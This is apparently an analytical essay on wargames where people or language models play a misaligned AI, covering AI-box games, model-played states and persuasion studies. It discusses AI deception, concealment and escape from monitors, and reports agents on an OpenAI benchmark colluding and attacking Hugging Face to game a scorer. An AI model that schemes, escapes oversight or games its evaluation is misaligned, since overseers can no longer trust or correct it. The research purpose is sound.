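*Intelligence Rising* is a more modest test, since it uses roles that the players had watched on the news for years. There is a US election every two turns, and when the presidency changes parties, the same players have to start acting for the new president. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that even US citizens were "not adept" at making this switch quickly.

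Democratic and Republican presidents hold the same office, command the same armed forces and receive much the same briefings. If switching between them is hard, switching from oneself to an AI ought to be harder. But part of the difficulty may be the speed of the change, and a player who had a week to prepare for the new president might have managed well. Speed also matters for people playing AIs, because in a game with several generations of AI, the same person may have to swap one set of goals for another between turns.

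The players, who came mostly from the United States and Europe, were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. The facilitators add that it is unclear whether confident players portray their roles more accurately. Players usually presented the Chinese government as steadier than the American one and at least as careful about AI safety, which may reflect either good judgement or limited knowledge of Chinese politics. Avin and colleagues had noticed in earlier games that many players had some idea of what an American president wants, but not of what the head of a technology company or an AI laboratory wants. Players have even less idea of what an AI would want, and a confident performance can hide this from both the player and everyone else.

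All of this rests on the impressions of three facilitators, who also designed the game and filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 games. They did not measure accuracy, and it is hard to see how they could have for a fictional president.

### Where human players go wrong

Mirror-imaging can distort how a player portrays an AI's goals even when the brief states them. A person told that the AI wants to continue existing will tend to add fear of death, and perhaps resentment towards whoever proposed the shutdown, though the brief mentions neither. Resentment would lead the AI to punish an engineer after the danger had passed, which would leave the AI worse off.

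Mirror-imaging also affects which plans players consider too laborious or slow. Nobody playing an AI in a four-hour game will suggest reading all 50,000 of a company's contracts to find one useful clause, because a human would never start, though the AI might finish in a morning. Players also get bored and make a move after two rounds of doing nothing, while an AI might wait ten years.

A player who knows about this error can overcorrect by making the AI cold and literal, which is also a human idea of a machine. Language models learn from human writing, and some of their habits of reasoning may be closer to ours than this stereotype implies. A player who assumes the AI thinks like a person could therefore be partly right, but has no good way of knowing where.

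Much of the stereotype of a misaligned AI comes from films and novels. A screenwriter needs the audience to understand the threat, so the machine usually makes its hostility obvious. Someone who plays the AI this way will be easy to recognise, and the other players may find the performance very believable because they have seen the same films. It may also be badly wrong, unless real AIs have learned the same behaviour from fiction in their training data.

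A subtler problem is that one person playing every copy of the AI makes a single choice for all of them. Suppose an AI runs as 200,000 copies, like Agent-3 in *AI 2027*, and all of them learn of a plan to deceive the company. If each copy has a one-in-1,000 chance of reporting the plan, about 200 will report it. Even if the chance is one in a million, there is an 18% chance that at least one copy will. But a player who asks what the AI would most likely do will decide that it would keep quiet, and then no copy reports the plan. These figures treat the copies as independent, and copies with the same weights and similar prompts might all stay silent together. The player is assuming that they would. An umpire who doubts this can roll dice to decide whether any copy reports the plan.

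Fatigue and emotion also affect the portrayal. The AI's capability usually rises each round while its player gets more tired, so the player is least alert when the AI is supposed to be most formidable. Emotion can also outlast the game. Armstrong cites a study in which smokers who played patients talking to a doctor responded emotionally and cut down on smoking for a long time afterwards. A person playing an AI will have coffee with the other players after the session, and may spare the feelings of whoever plays the president, which the brief gives the AI no reason to do.

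The last limit is the players' imagination. A reader of *AI 2027* asked online why Agent-4 does so little to save itself when its developers close in on it, and suggested several things it might have tried. One of the forecast's authors replied that none of these had happened in the team's games, and that the players had perhaps lacked imagination. The author found the ideas plausible, though possibly riskier than the reader thought. Since a reader could think of moves that never came up in the games, a strategy's absence from them is poor evidence that an AI would not use it. The AI may have been in that position in only a few games, and its players had minutes to respond, while the reader had no time limit.

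Military red teams, which play the enemy against their own side, can correct their mistakes by studying the enemy. The Royal Navy's unit in the Second World War was guessing at how U-boats attacked, but it could check its guesses against the losses of real convoys. Someone playing an AI has less evidence to work from. Palisade published the transcripts of its shutdown experiments, which Clark links to, and an organiser could attach a few pages of such material to the brief. The transcripts might correct a player's belief that an AI always announces its intentions, but the models in them are much weaker than the AI in a typical game, so they can't show how a superintelligence would plan.

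### The AI-box games

People were playing AIs well before these exercises. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superhuman AI, was arguing with people who thought such a system would be safe if its developers sealed it off and let it communicate only through text. They were sure they would never let it out. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI while one of them played the gatekeeper, who could release it.

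The first two games had almost no rules beyond secrecy and a minimum length of two hours, according to Yudkowsky's page on the experiment. Under the fuller protocol he wrote afterwards, the AI's player may not offer the gatekeeper anything in the real world, such as money. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the whole period but may resist by any means, including stepping out of character and simply saying no. Release counts only if the gatekeeper grants it knowingly and voluntarily. Yudkowsky would have paid $10 if he had failed in the first game and $20 in the second.

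In Yudkowsky's first two games as the AI, both gatekeepers let him out. According to a forum discussion titled *AI in a box*, the first had thought this unlikely and the second had not thought it possible. The wiki article *AI-box experiment* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he then played three more games for higher stakes, won one, lost two and stopped. His known record is three wins in five games.

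Other people have played since. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a software engineer describes a game against a housemate that lasted about four hours. The engineer had been certain of winning, since the rules allowed a gatekeeper to ignore even a perfect argument, but ended the game with their head on the desk, too tired to move. The two dropped the stake and did not follow the rules' advice to register the game in advance. It matters more that the housemate, who played the AI, already knew the engineer well. The engineer responds that an AI with access to years of someone's private messages would know them well too.

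These results are weak evidence of how often such an AI would get out. Players on both sides were self-selected. Yudkowsky decided whom to play and when to stop, and people who are sure they cannot lose may not be typical gatekeepers. Some results also go unreported. Two readers of the engineer's account said they had won as gatekeepers, one of them easily, and one wondered whether people tend not to write up a win they expected. The effect could be large. If the AI won ten of 100 games, and players wrote up eight of those wins but only nine of the gatekeepers' 90, the AI would have won eight of the 17 published games, or 47%, when its true rate was 10%.

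Under the rules, players may reveal only the outcome unless both agree to say more. Yudkowsky's reasoning, as players recall it, was that anyone shown one winning approach would say they could have resisted it, and would overlook the others they had not thought of. The engineer also defends the secrecy on the grounds that neither player would have spoken so freely if they had expected an audience. But it prevents anyone else from telling why a gatekeeper gave in. One reader pointed out that a gatekeeper might have agreed to lose to make people take the danger seriously, or might have accepted a bribe. Another objection is that every gatekeeper knows no real AI will go free. The engineer accepts that the stakes were lower but replies that the task was easier too, since a real guard would have to hold out every working day against something much cleverer.

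The games hardly count as portrayals of an AI, because the gatekeeper does not have to believe in the character and the AI's player does not have to act as an AI would. One reader said they could not imagine winning if they had to sound like GPT-4, a language model of the time. Another replied that the rules do not require this, because the game concerns a future AI far more capable than GPT-4.

That freedom suits the claim the games are meant to test. If someone insists that no careful person would ever release the AI, a human player who honestly secures one release proves them wrong, whether or not an AI would have gone about it in the same way. A crisis game can test a similar claim, for example that no president would give an AI control of the power grid, even if the person playing the AI behaves nothing like a machine. The organisers would need a record of how the president came to agree.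 One reader of the engineer's account proposed letting a trusted third party read the conversation and report only whether the result was honest. In a crisis game, the umpire could do this without publishing the conversation.

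## Can a language model play the AI instead?

People who play an AI get tired, overhear their neighbours and can hold only one conversation at a time. A language model in the same role avoids most of these problems, and it is itself an AI. Organisers have started to give models roles in crisis games, but very rarely the role of the AI.

In a game, a model can play the AI, as Adler did, play a state or a company, such as Russia or a rival AI firm, or act as the umpire and decide what the players' actions lead to. Most of the published evidence concerns models playing states. It can show that a model stays in a role for several turns and puts pressure on people, but it is much less useful for judging whether a model can portray a misaligned AI.

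*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 unclassified studies of AI in wargames and argues that language models are rapidly approaching human experts at strategic planning and will one day surpass them. If this is right, a model playing the AI will find better plans than most people would. But it may not choose the plans that an AI with the brief's goals would choose, because a model can be good at strategy and bad at playing a role.

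### How to seat a model

Snow Globe, an open-source program from IQT Labs, has all the parts needed for a language model to play the AI. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes the program, which is designed for games played entirely in text, where models, people or a mix of both can take any seat. A human player reads on a web page the text that the program would otherwise send to a model, and types a reply.

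**The role prompt.** Each model player in Snow Globe has a persona, which is a written description of its outlook. Every turn, the program sends the model this persona, the record of the game so far and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" To seat a model as an AI, the organisers would replace the persona with the AI's brief and a list of its powers. For Meridian, the invented AI of the earlier examples, the instructions around the brief might read:

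> You are playing Meridian in a crisis game. Everything Meridian knows is in the brief and the record below. Each turn, write three things: a private note to the umpire saying what you want, what you plan and which plans you rejected; what you say to the other players; and up to two actions. If you are unwilling to play some part of this role, write "out of game" and explain why.

A language model has no access to earlier turns unless the program sends them again. Snow Globe keeps a list of everything that has happened and who did it. In a long game, somebody may have to shorten the list, and the model playing the AI will no longer have the information they cut.

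Snow Globe can keep messages private by giving each player a separate, incomplete record, so each copy of an AI can have its own. A model playing Meridian couldn't overhear what the chief of staff told the president about the auditor, because that conversation would not be in its record.

In a game around a table, a person acts as the relay, typing in what the players say to the AI and passing back its replies. The relay has to keep the private note private and should log every change to the model's words. A word limit on its replies also helps. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes a game in April 2025 in which six people worked with model assistants. The players' behaviour suggested that they disliked long answers, even when the content was useful.

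**Adjudication.** Someone other than the model playing the AI should rule on its actions, or the umpire will again control the AI. Snow Globe can also use a model as the umpire, with the instruction "Weave these plans into a cohesive narrative of what happens in the next month", followed by "Include unexpected consequences." Hogan and Brennen found that the model umpire sometimes repeated itself or made up plans that no player had proposed. Made-up plans would do real damage in a game with a hidden AI, because the record would show the AI pursuing a scheme that its player never chose.

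A few seminars at the US Army War College have tried a simple tabletop exercise in which language models sped up adjudication, according to the college's online publication War Room (2026). The overall success rate of the AI's plans can hide how unsteady such rulings are. When Epstein replaced a rulebook's odds with those of a panel of four model judges, 40 of 378 outcomes changed, but the total number of successes differed by only eight because most of the changes cancelled out.

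### A model for every company

One simulation of the race to AGI has language models play the companies that made them. Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind and a DeepSeek model plays DeepSeek. This is again a test of the second job, because the models play companies and none plays an AI with aims of its own.

Each turn covers a year. The models can send one another short messages. Each then proposes up to two actions from a list of seven, such as buying computing power or lobbying its government, without seeing the others' proposals. A jury of three models checks the proposals against the rules. A company whose proposal fails may revise it twice before it loses the turn. Other juries then score how the world is doing and how well each company behaved.

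The makers have run dozens of three-turn games and treat the results as preliminary. The world's final prosperity scores were higher in games where the companies used the message channel. The DeepSeek model kept moving its company towards openness, apparently against its starting values, and the makers do not know why. Companies in this version always tell the truth about their actions, so the game cannot yet represent a schemer.

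The scoring also has a weakness, because the juries include three of the models that play the game, Claude, GPT and Gemini, but not DeepSeek. Claude consistently improved most on its starting position. That may reflect good play, but Epstein cites research in which model judges favoured their own writing, and favoured it more the better they could recognise it. He used scripted players in his own test so that no model would judge its developer's entry.

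The AI Futures Project has considered using models on a much larger scale. In the notice *help the ai 2027 team make an online agi wargame*, the team looked for a developer to build an online version of its exercise that might eventually reach millions of people. Models could play the other characters, so the game would not need a facilitator. Someone playing the president at home might face separate models as China, the leading company and presumably the AI. One commenter urged the team to allow any mix of people and models from the start, because designs that assume a single human are hard to change later.

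Without a facilitator, nobody would notice if the model playing the AI drifted from its brief. A player who met an unusually trusting AI might conclude that the danger was small, when the model had just stopped following its instruction to hide something. The designers could have a second model compare each move with the brief, but that model might also make mistakes.

### Do models stay in their roles?

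The largest comparison between models and people, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), is now mostly of historical interest because it used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In the study, 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised an American president on a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. The models faced the same crisis in separate games. In each game, one model wrote a discussion among six imaginary officials and then chose the team's actions. All the players, human or simulated, represented a government.

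The game offered 21 actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 ten and GPT-4o nine. These counts treat every action as equally important, so GPT-3.5, the oldest model, was not necessarily the most human. It was also more inclined than the other two to open fire on the Chinese vessels.

The imaginary officials hardly ever disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they had to discuss the matter before agreeing. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". They also described everyone on a team as strict pacifists, then as aggressive sociopaths, and found no statistically significant difference in what the teams did. A model that plays pacifists and sociopaths the same way is of no use in a role that is supposed to depend on the goals in the brief.

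Hogan and Brennen got a different result. In their test, two models led fictional countries that both claimed the same province. The "dove" role put avoiding war above everything else, while the "hawk" role put the national aim first, even if that meant war. Hogan and Brennen ran each pairing 20 times. Two doves fought in one run, a dove and a hawk in four, and two hawks in 14.

Only the jump to 14 is clear evidence. If the first two pairings were equally likely to fight, chance would produce a gap at least as large as one against four about a third of the time. The hawk's persona also mentioned starting a war, so the models did not have to infer what a hawk might do. But the test suggests how to write a brief for a model. Hogan and Brennen gave each model a goal and said what it would sacrifice for it. Lamparth and colleagues gave one model a list of personality traits for a whole team,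 but thought that role-playing each official separately might work better.

The choice of model matters too. Brennan and colleagues found that Mistral 7B, a small model, often drifted towards diplomatic negotiation even when its persona called for something else. The larger GPT-3.5 did this less. In their experience, larger models generally capture more of a persona's nuances. Their personas were assistants and national leaders, but a model with the same tendency playing a misaligned AI would keep offering talks when its brief told it to stall.

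### A model as Russia

In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University had a model play Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries, and it published its report in June 2026. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform escorted by warships had anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The participants had half an hour each turn to choose a response by majority. If they ran out of time, the alliance did nothing that turn, though countries could still act alone.

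An off-the-shelf ChatGPT model made Russia's decisions. Its prompt assigned weights to Russian institutions, the largest to Putin's regime, and set a penalty for escalation based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. The weights could shift during play; for example, the Ministry of Defence's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force. A gamemaster checked the model's output for obvious errors but did not rewrite its decisions.

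The model was good at creating problems for the attachés. When Norway tried to board the platform, it sent armed coastguard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, staged media footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and began deniable underwater operations. The attachés split between those who wanted to press on and those who feared losing the argument in public. At another point, the model made up a legal basis for Russia's presence, and the attachés had to debate how to answer a false but plausible claim. Its fast replies also kept them under pressure.

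Four outside experts on Russia and the attachés themselves then judged the performance. They recognised Russia's preference for ambiguous and deniable moves but found the model's Russia too logical and measured. It never made a direct nuclear threat, opened a personal channel to another head of state or did anything out of proportion. The model played Russia as a well-run bureaucracy rather than a government that revolves around one man. The prompt made Putin's regime the top priority but didn't describe his appetite for risk, what provokes him or how he likes to signal.

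The experts also found the model's play lacking in Russia's strategic culture, meaning the habits and assumptions that a country brings to a crisis. They described leaders who care about status and visible strength, expect the West to back down, and will accept heavy material losses to avoid humiliation. The prompt included none of this, and it also left out the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The model's operations ran without the corruption, breakdowns and bad information that hamper real ones. The model also got some facts wrong. It offered Poland better terms for liquefied gas that Russia does not sell to Poland, and it based a "safety zone" on a treaty that does not provide for one, as the Latvian attaché pointed out during play.

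It is hard to tell how much of the caution came from the model. The institute attributes it to both the penalty for escalation and the tendency of such models to give reasonable, consensus-style answers, and one game is not enough to separate their effects. The judges also had no human team playing Russia to compare it with.

The most useful finding for casting a model as the AI is that it played a calm, methodical planner when its instructions didn't cover a situation. The Russia experts could see that this was wrong because they knew Russia. Most people expect a misaligned AI to behave this way, so players in a game about AI probably wouldn't question the same default, and there is no expert on superhuman AI who could correct it from experience.

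The institute's remedies carry over more easily. It wants future prompts to set a clear objective at the start, visible to the gamemaster, and to make the model list the alternatives it rejected and explain why. It also wants particular events to trigger bigger shifts in behaviour, such as a sharp rise in risk-taking after a humiliation. A brief in which the AI's goals switch when its developers plan to replace it uses the same device.

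### Nuclear crises between models

A few months later, models playing states behaved almost the opposite way. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, in scenarios ranging from a dispute over resources to a threat to the regime's survival.

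Each turn, the model first assessed the situation, its opponent and its own abilities, then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it chose a public signal of what it intended and a private action, and the two did not have to match. Both sides moved at once, picking from 30 verbal descriptions that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

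Separating signals from actions would suit an AI player well, because it records each deception as it happens. When the stakes were low, Claude's public signals matched its actions 84% of the time. In the middle range of escalation, its actions went further than its signals 70% of the time. An organiser could use the same comparison to measure whether a model playing Meridian is honest about small matters and misleading about large ones.

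Payne let the models' memory of older moves fade, except for serious betrayals, because human memory works somewhat like that. An AI with access to its own logs would forget nothing, so a designer who uses his set-up for the AI's role should probably leave out the fading memory.

As leaders, Claude used nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%, mostly on the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7% of all actions.

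Deadlines changed GPT-5.2 most. In scenarios without one, it was restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight, and its median peak escalation rose from nuclear posturing to a level beyond threats against the enemy's homeland. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. Payne concedes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios might have contributed. He concludes that a model that looks safe in one time frame may be dangerous in another.

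Neither these games nor the Svalbard game shows whether models are naturally warlike or cautious. The Svalbard prompt penalised escalation, while the prompt in these games offered a ladder that ended in nuclear war and put the leader's reputation at stake, and every match finished with a winner and a loser. The models differed too, but both results are consistent with a simple explanation: how a model plays a state depends heavily on how the organisers describe the situation. The same is probably true of a model playing an AI.

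### The rare case of a model playing the AI

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) contains one of the few tests of the first job, using short games for three models. One plays a fictional company's AI, which tries to gain trust and escape, another plays the monitor that guards it, and a third narrates. After five steps, the researchers ask the narrator whether the AI escaped. They ran 50 games for each pairing.

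Stronger models did not do noticeably better as the AI, perhaps because all the models used roughly similar strategies. That similarity is a reason to doubt that a model will supply ideas no person would have. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play, so the researchers left it out. In 12% of the transcripts, the scientist whom the AI tried to win over was named Dr Anya Sharma, a name the researchers traced to a character on a chat site.

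The games differ greatly from a four-hour exercise with people playing the other roles. No human had to decide whether to trust the AI, and a model judged each escape. The researchers also say that role-playing an escape differs significantly from escaping, since a model that can think of a clever plan might not be able to carry it out.

### What a model adds

A language model has some advantages over a person in playing the AI. It is more like the character it portrays. It can read a company's 50,000 contracts if the umpire has them, and two copies of it with separate records would probably guess each other's answers better than two people in separate rooms.

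Using a model also helps with the problem that one person makes a single choice on behalf of every copy of the AI. Organisers can put the same decision to a model 1,000 times and count how often it reports a plan to deceive the company. If it never does, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), which would mean about 600 reports among 200,000 copies. So 1,000 runs without a report can't rule out a whistleblower, but they are better evidence than a human player's guess.

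A chat assistant resembles the AI in the game in how it runs, but what the player most needs to portray is that AI's misalignment and much greater capability. Developers have trained the assistant to be helpful and avoid harm, so an ambitious human may be closer to the misaligned AI in motivation.

Repeated runs are also quick only when models play every role. Snow Globe can run a short tabletop exercise in less than a minute on an ordinary gaming computer, while people may need 20 minutes or more. If officials play the other roles, a second run takes another afternoon.

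Panda and Reddie (2026) raise a more basic objection to all-model games in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, and that models playing them produce data about models. They would rather use models to write scenarios, help players think through an adversary's likely responses and analyse the transcripts afterwards. This is a good objection to using models in a game about how presidents behave. But the organisers of a game about AI might want data about models, provided it reflects the model's own behaviour rather than the role it was given.

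One compromise is to have a person play the AI with a language model as an adviser. In the CIA's game, three-quarters of those who answered the question said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. That was probably three people out of four, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number. This is very weak evidence, but the arrangement is easy to try and addresses one of a human player's main weaknesses, running out of ideas.

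### Refusals, good manners and borrowed characters

A refusal from a model causes more confusion in the AI's seat than anywhere else. Everyone can see that something has gone wrong if the model playing France declines to discuss an attack, but if the model playing the AI refuses to help train its successor, the other players may take this for a strike, like the ones human AI players have called. The company might then offer concessions to a character that was not planning a strike. The "out of game" line in the sample prompt is meant to prevent this confusion, but a model may not always use it. A short trial with every kind of request likely to come up will show the organisers most of the refusals beforehand. In a small trial, Epstein met a refusal even from a model acting as judge.

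The evidence on agreeableness is mixed. The officials in Lamparth and colleagues' games agreed with one another about everything, and Mistral 7B kept returning to negotiation, whereas none of Payne's leaders would concede anything. Newer models may be less agreeable, or they may be agreeable to whoever wrote the prompt, in which case they will play a stubborn leader as willingly as a friendly one. A model that always agrees or never concedes would spoil a game in which the AI is supposed to bargain. Organisers can check for both problems by offering the model one deal that it should accept under its brief and another that it should refuse.

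Models may also copy characters from their training data. Panda and Reddie suggest that Payne's models escalated because public writing on nuclear strategy is full of threats and resolve, and has much less on how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, and their private doubts seldom reach that data. Panda and Reddie offer this as a plausible explanation but have not tested it.

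If they are right, a model playing the AI should have the same problem. A model that has read *AI 2027* might play Agent-4 regardless of its brief. The recurring Dr Sharma is a small sign that models reuse familiar characters. One test would be to give the model the same situation with the AI replaced by a human employee who faces dismissal. If the employee cooperates and the AI schemes, with the same goals and opportunities, the difference comes from the model's idea of an AI.

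### A role is not a disposition

When a model plays Meridian and hides something from the company, it is following a brief to value survival, with permission to leave things out. People in the room may feel that they have caught a real AI scheming, but the performance doesn't show that the model is disposed to scheme, just as playing a poisoner doesn't show that an actor wants to poison people. The disposition that matters for safety is what a model tends to do when nobody has given it a part.

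A model's personality and the role it plays are easy to confuse, even in careful work. Payne describes Gemini as "the madman" because it embraced unpredictability, and quotes its remarks about using its reputation as a tool. But one of the two leaders in his game was described as unpredictable, and when Claude played this leader against a copy of itself, it also wrote about exploiting an "unpredictable reputation". The role explains part of what looks like personality, but not all of it, since GPT-5.2 played the same country in some games and never treated unpredictability as a strategy.

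Organisers can begin to separate the two by changing one thing at a time. Suppose they run Meridian's meeting with the auditor 100 times for each of two models, first with a brief to put survival above everything and then with a brief to be open with its developers. They count how often Meridian conceals the missing computing power. The figures are invented.

| | Brief puts survival first | Brief says to be open |
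|---|---|---|
| Model A | 82 | 3 |
| Model B | 78 | 41 |

The models look almost the same with the first brief but differ with the second. Model A conceals when its role calls for it and hardly ever otherwise, so its 82 concealments are evidence about the brief. Model B conceals in 41 games even though its brief tells it not to. It may be poor at following briefs, it may assume that any AI in a crisis game must be hiding something, or its training may have left it with a tendency to conceal. The last possibility would deserve investigation outside the game.

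Good behaviour in the game is no more conclusive than bad behaviour. A model that plays an honest AI for four hours has shown that it can follow that brief too. It may also act differently when it knows a situation is fictional than when it believes the situation is real, and in a crisis game the first line of the prompt makes clear that it is playing a game.

### No live tools

A model needs only text to play the AI. When Meridian rents servers in Singapore, the model writes a sentence and the umpire rolls the dice. Organisers should not give the model a working web browser, an e-mail account or the ability to run programs, because a model told to play an AI escaping from its company might use them to take real actions in character.

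In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The exercise that Epstein used for his experiment is based on another case from the same month, in which AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In both cases the models were being tested on their skills and had tools. A crisis game need not risk a real breach, because it doesn't depend on the AI's actions being real.

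Some chat services search the web or run code unless the user turns these features off, so the organisers should check the settings before the session. They can instead run a small model on a laptop with no network connection, which also keeps officials' remarks out of a company's logs, but Brennan and colleagues' experience suggests that a small model will stay in role less well. To search the news within the game, the model writes a query, and the umpire answers it from the events of the game.

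## What can a game with an AI player show about real AI systems?

Participants can learn a good deal from a game about how people respond to a misaligned AI, because the other players are real people. They can also learn which preparations are missing, because they may look for a plan during play and find that it doesn't exist. Whether a person or a language model plays the AI, a game that ends with the AI in control doesn't show how likely that is to happen in reality.

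### What one game is enough to show

A single game can disprove a claim that something would never happen. Suppose an official is sure that no government would connect an AI to the power grid without an audit, and a group of her colleagues then does it in the second turn. That refutes her claim, as long as the AI player persuaded them with an offer that a real AI could make.

Organisers can also check after the game whether an apparent gap in a plan is real. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, all four groups wanted to shut down the infected robots and control systems, but Smith and colleagues report that participants doubted the government could shut down only those. Organisers can ask the agencies and manufacturers concerned whether it could. The answer will be useful even if the scenario is very unlikely, because a hostile state could attack the same machines.

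Evidence about human reactions depends on who plays. In quite a few games of *Intelligence Rising*, Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw the side behind in the race attack the leader to stop it from finishing. In the few games where the players agreed to slow down, at least one party usually broke the agreement. But at least 39 of the 43 games included people with expert knowledge of AI, and all the conference games took place at effective altruism events, where many people worry about AI. A cabinet that has never discussed the subject might react differently.

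The AI player's moves are useful mainly as additions to a list of possible AI behaviours. Once an AI player has refused to build a successor, planners can consider what they would do if a real AI refused, however rare that may be. But a few games won't complete the list. If players think of a strategy in one game out of ten, organisers who run ten games have a 65% chance of seeing it at least once. If it never appears in those ten games, players might still use it in as many as three games out of ten.

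### Why the AI's win rate proves little

If an organiser runs only one game and the AI wins it, the standard 95% confidence interval for the AI's win rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. The lower end is 2.5% because an AI with that win rate would win a single game only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is 100% because one win can't rule out an AI that always wins. If the AI wins seven games out of ten, the lower end is the win rate at which it would win seven or more 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which it would win seven or fewer 2.5% of the time.

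| AI wins | Games | 95% interval for the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5–100% |
| 7 | 10 | 35–93% |
| 35 | 50 | 55–82% |
| 70 | 100 | 60–79% |

Even these intervals are too narrow for most crisis games, because the calculation treats the games as repeated trials of the same thing. Games differ in scenario, players and umpire. Suppose the AI wins 90% of games with an indifferent president and 10% of games with a worried one. An organiser who runs equal numbers of each will find a win rate of about 50%, which is wrong for both kinds of game.

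Games that share an umpire also resemble one another. If two umpires run five games each, and the results of games with the same umpire have a correlation of 0.5, the ten games contain about as much information as 3.3 independent ones (10 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5)). With two wins in three games, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from 9% to 99%.

Even a perfectly measured win rate would describe only the game, because the designer chooses how often the AI is misaligned and the umpire's odds largely determine how often a misaligned AI wins. If three of the six goals an AI player can draw are misaligned, and misaligned AIs win 70% of the time, 35% of games end in a takeover. If the designer replaces two of the misaligned goals with aligned ones, the figure falls to about 12%, although nothing about real AI has changed.

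### Persuasion as a test case

The participant who described "Optimal China" thought an AI could in effect take over early by advising everyone who mattered, but doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the games. Researchers have now partly measured how persuasive real AIs are.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026 and since revised) reports four experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and others. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

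The AI models raised agreement by about 13 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, raised it by about eight points more than the neutral chat, although they had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised donations by 21p, and talking to professional fundraisers raised them by 7p.

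A designer therefore no longer has to assume that an AI can out-argue expert humans in a short text conversation, but an AI's control over a president is still an assumption. A shift of thirteen points could change the decision of a minister who starts at 45 and signs anything above 50, but not that of one who starts at 20.

The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from how much it wrote. It sent messages of almost 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A person playing the AI at a table has the same limits, so their failure to persuade the president is weak evidence that an AI would fail. When a language model plays the AI instead, organisers have to choose whether to limit the length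 of its answers. Players dislike long answers, but a word limit may remove much of what makes the model persuasive.

The extra claims didn't have to be true. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell when their partner's claims were false. An umpire who expects the president to recognize a dishonest AI adviser is probably too optimistic.

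The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and neither the human persuaders' effect nor any effect on donations was still detectable. In a game, by contrast, once an umpire rules that the AI has won over the defence minister, the minister may stay won over until the end.

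An adviser talks to the same person every day, and the study did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. If eight weekly conversations each added 13 points and nothing faded, the total would be 104 points, more than the whole scale allows. If only the first had any effect, the total would stay at 13. Any figure a designer picks between these is a guess. The participants were also strangers to their partners, had little at stake and had no staff to warn them. The AIs were told to persuade, so the results don't show whether a model would try to persuade people for purposes of its own.

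A game could help with some of this if the person playing the president privately rated their willingness to sign a treaty from 0 to 100, before their first conversation with the AI and again each turn. The organisers could then see whether the president's view shifted gradually, all at once or not at all. For comparison, a human adviser could make the same case in some sessions. The organisers would still be measuring one player's effect on another, but they would have an observation instead of the umpire's guess.

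### Played AIs and the Hugging Face agents

People who write briefs can now compare them with records of what AI agents have done. One of the most detailed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities and conduct. For the report, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

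OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. Early on, they worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they believed that the test's automatic scorer would check their transcripts for cheating and fail them. As far as the investigators could tell, it made no such check. METR concludes that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

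Few people playing an AI would have come up with this. One of the investigators wrote that she had expected to find agents stealing the answers, the obvious reason to cheat. The agents' actual aim was just as narrow, but they did something much larger and stranger because of a false belief about how OpenAI would mark them.

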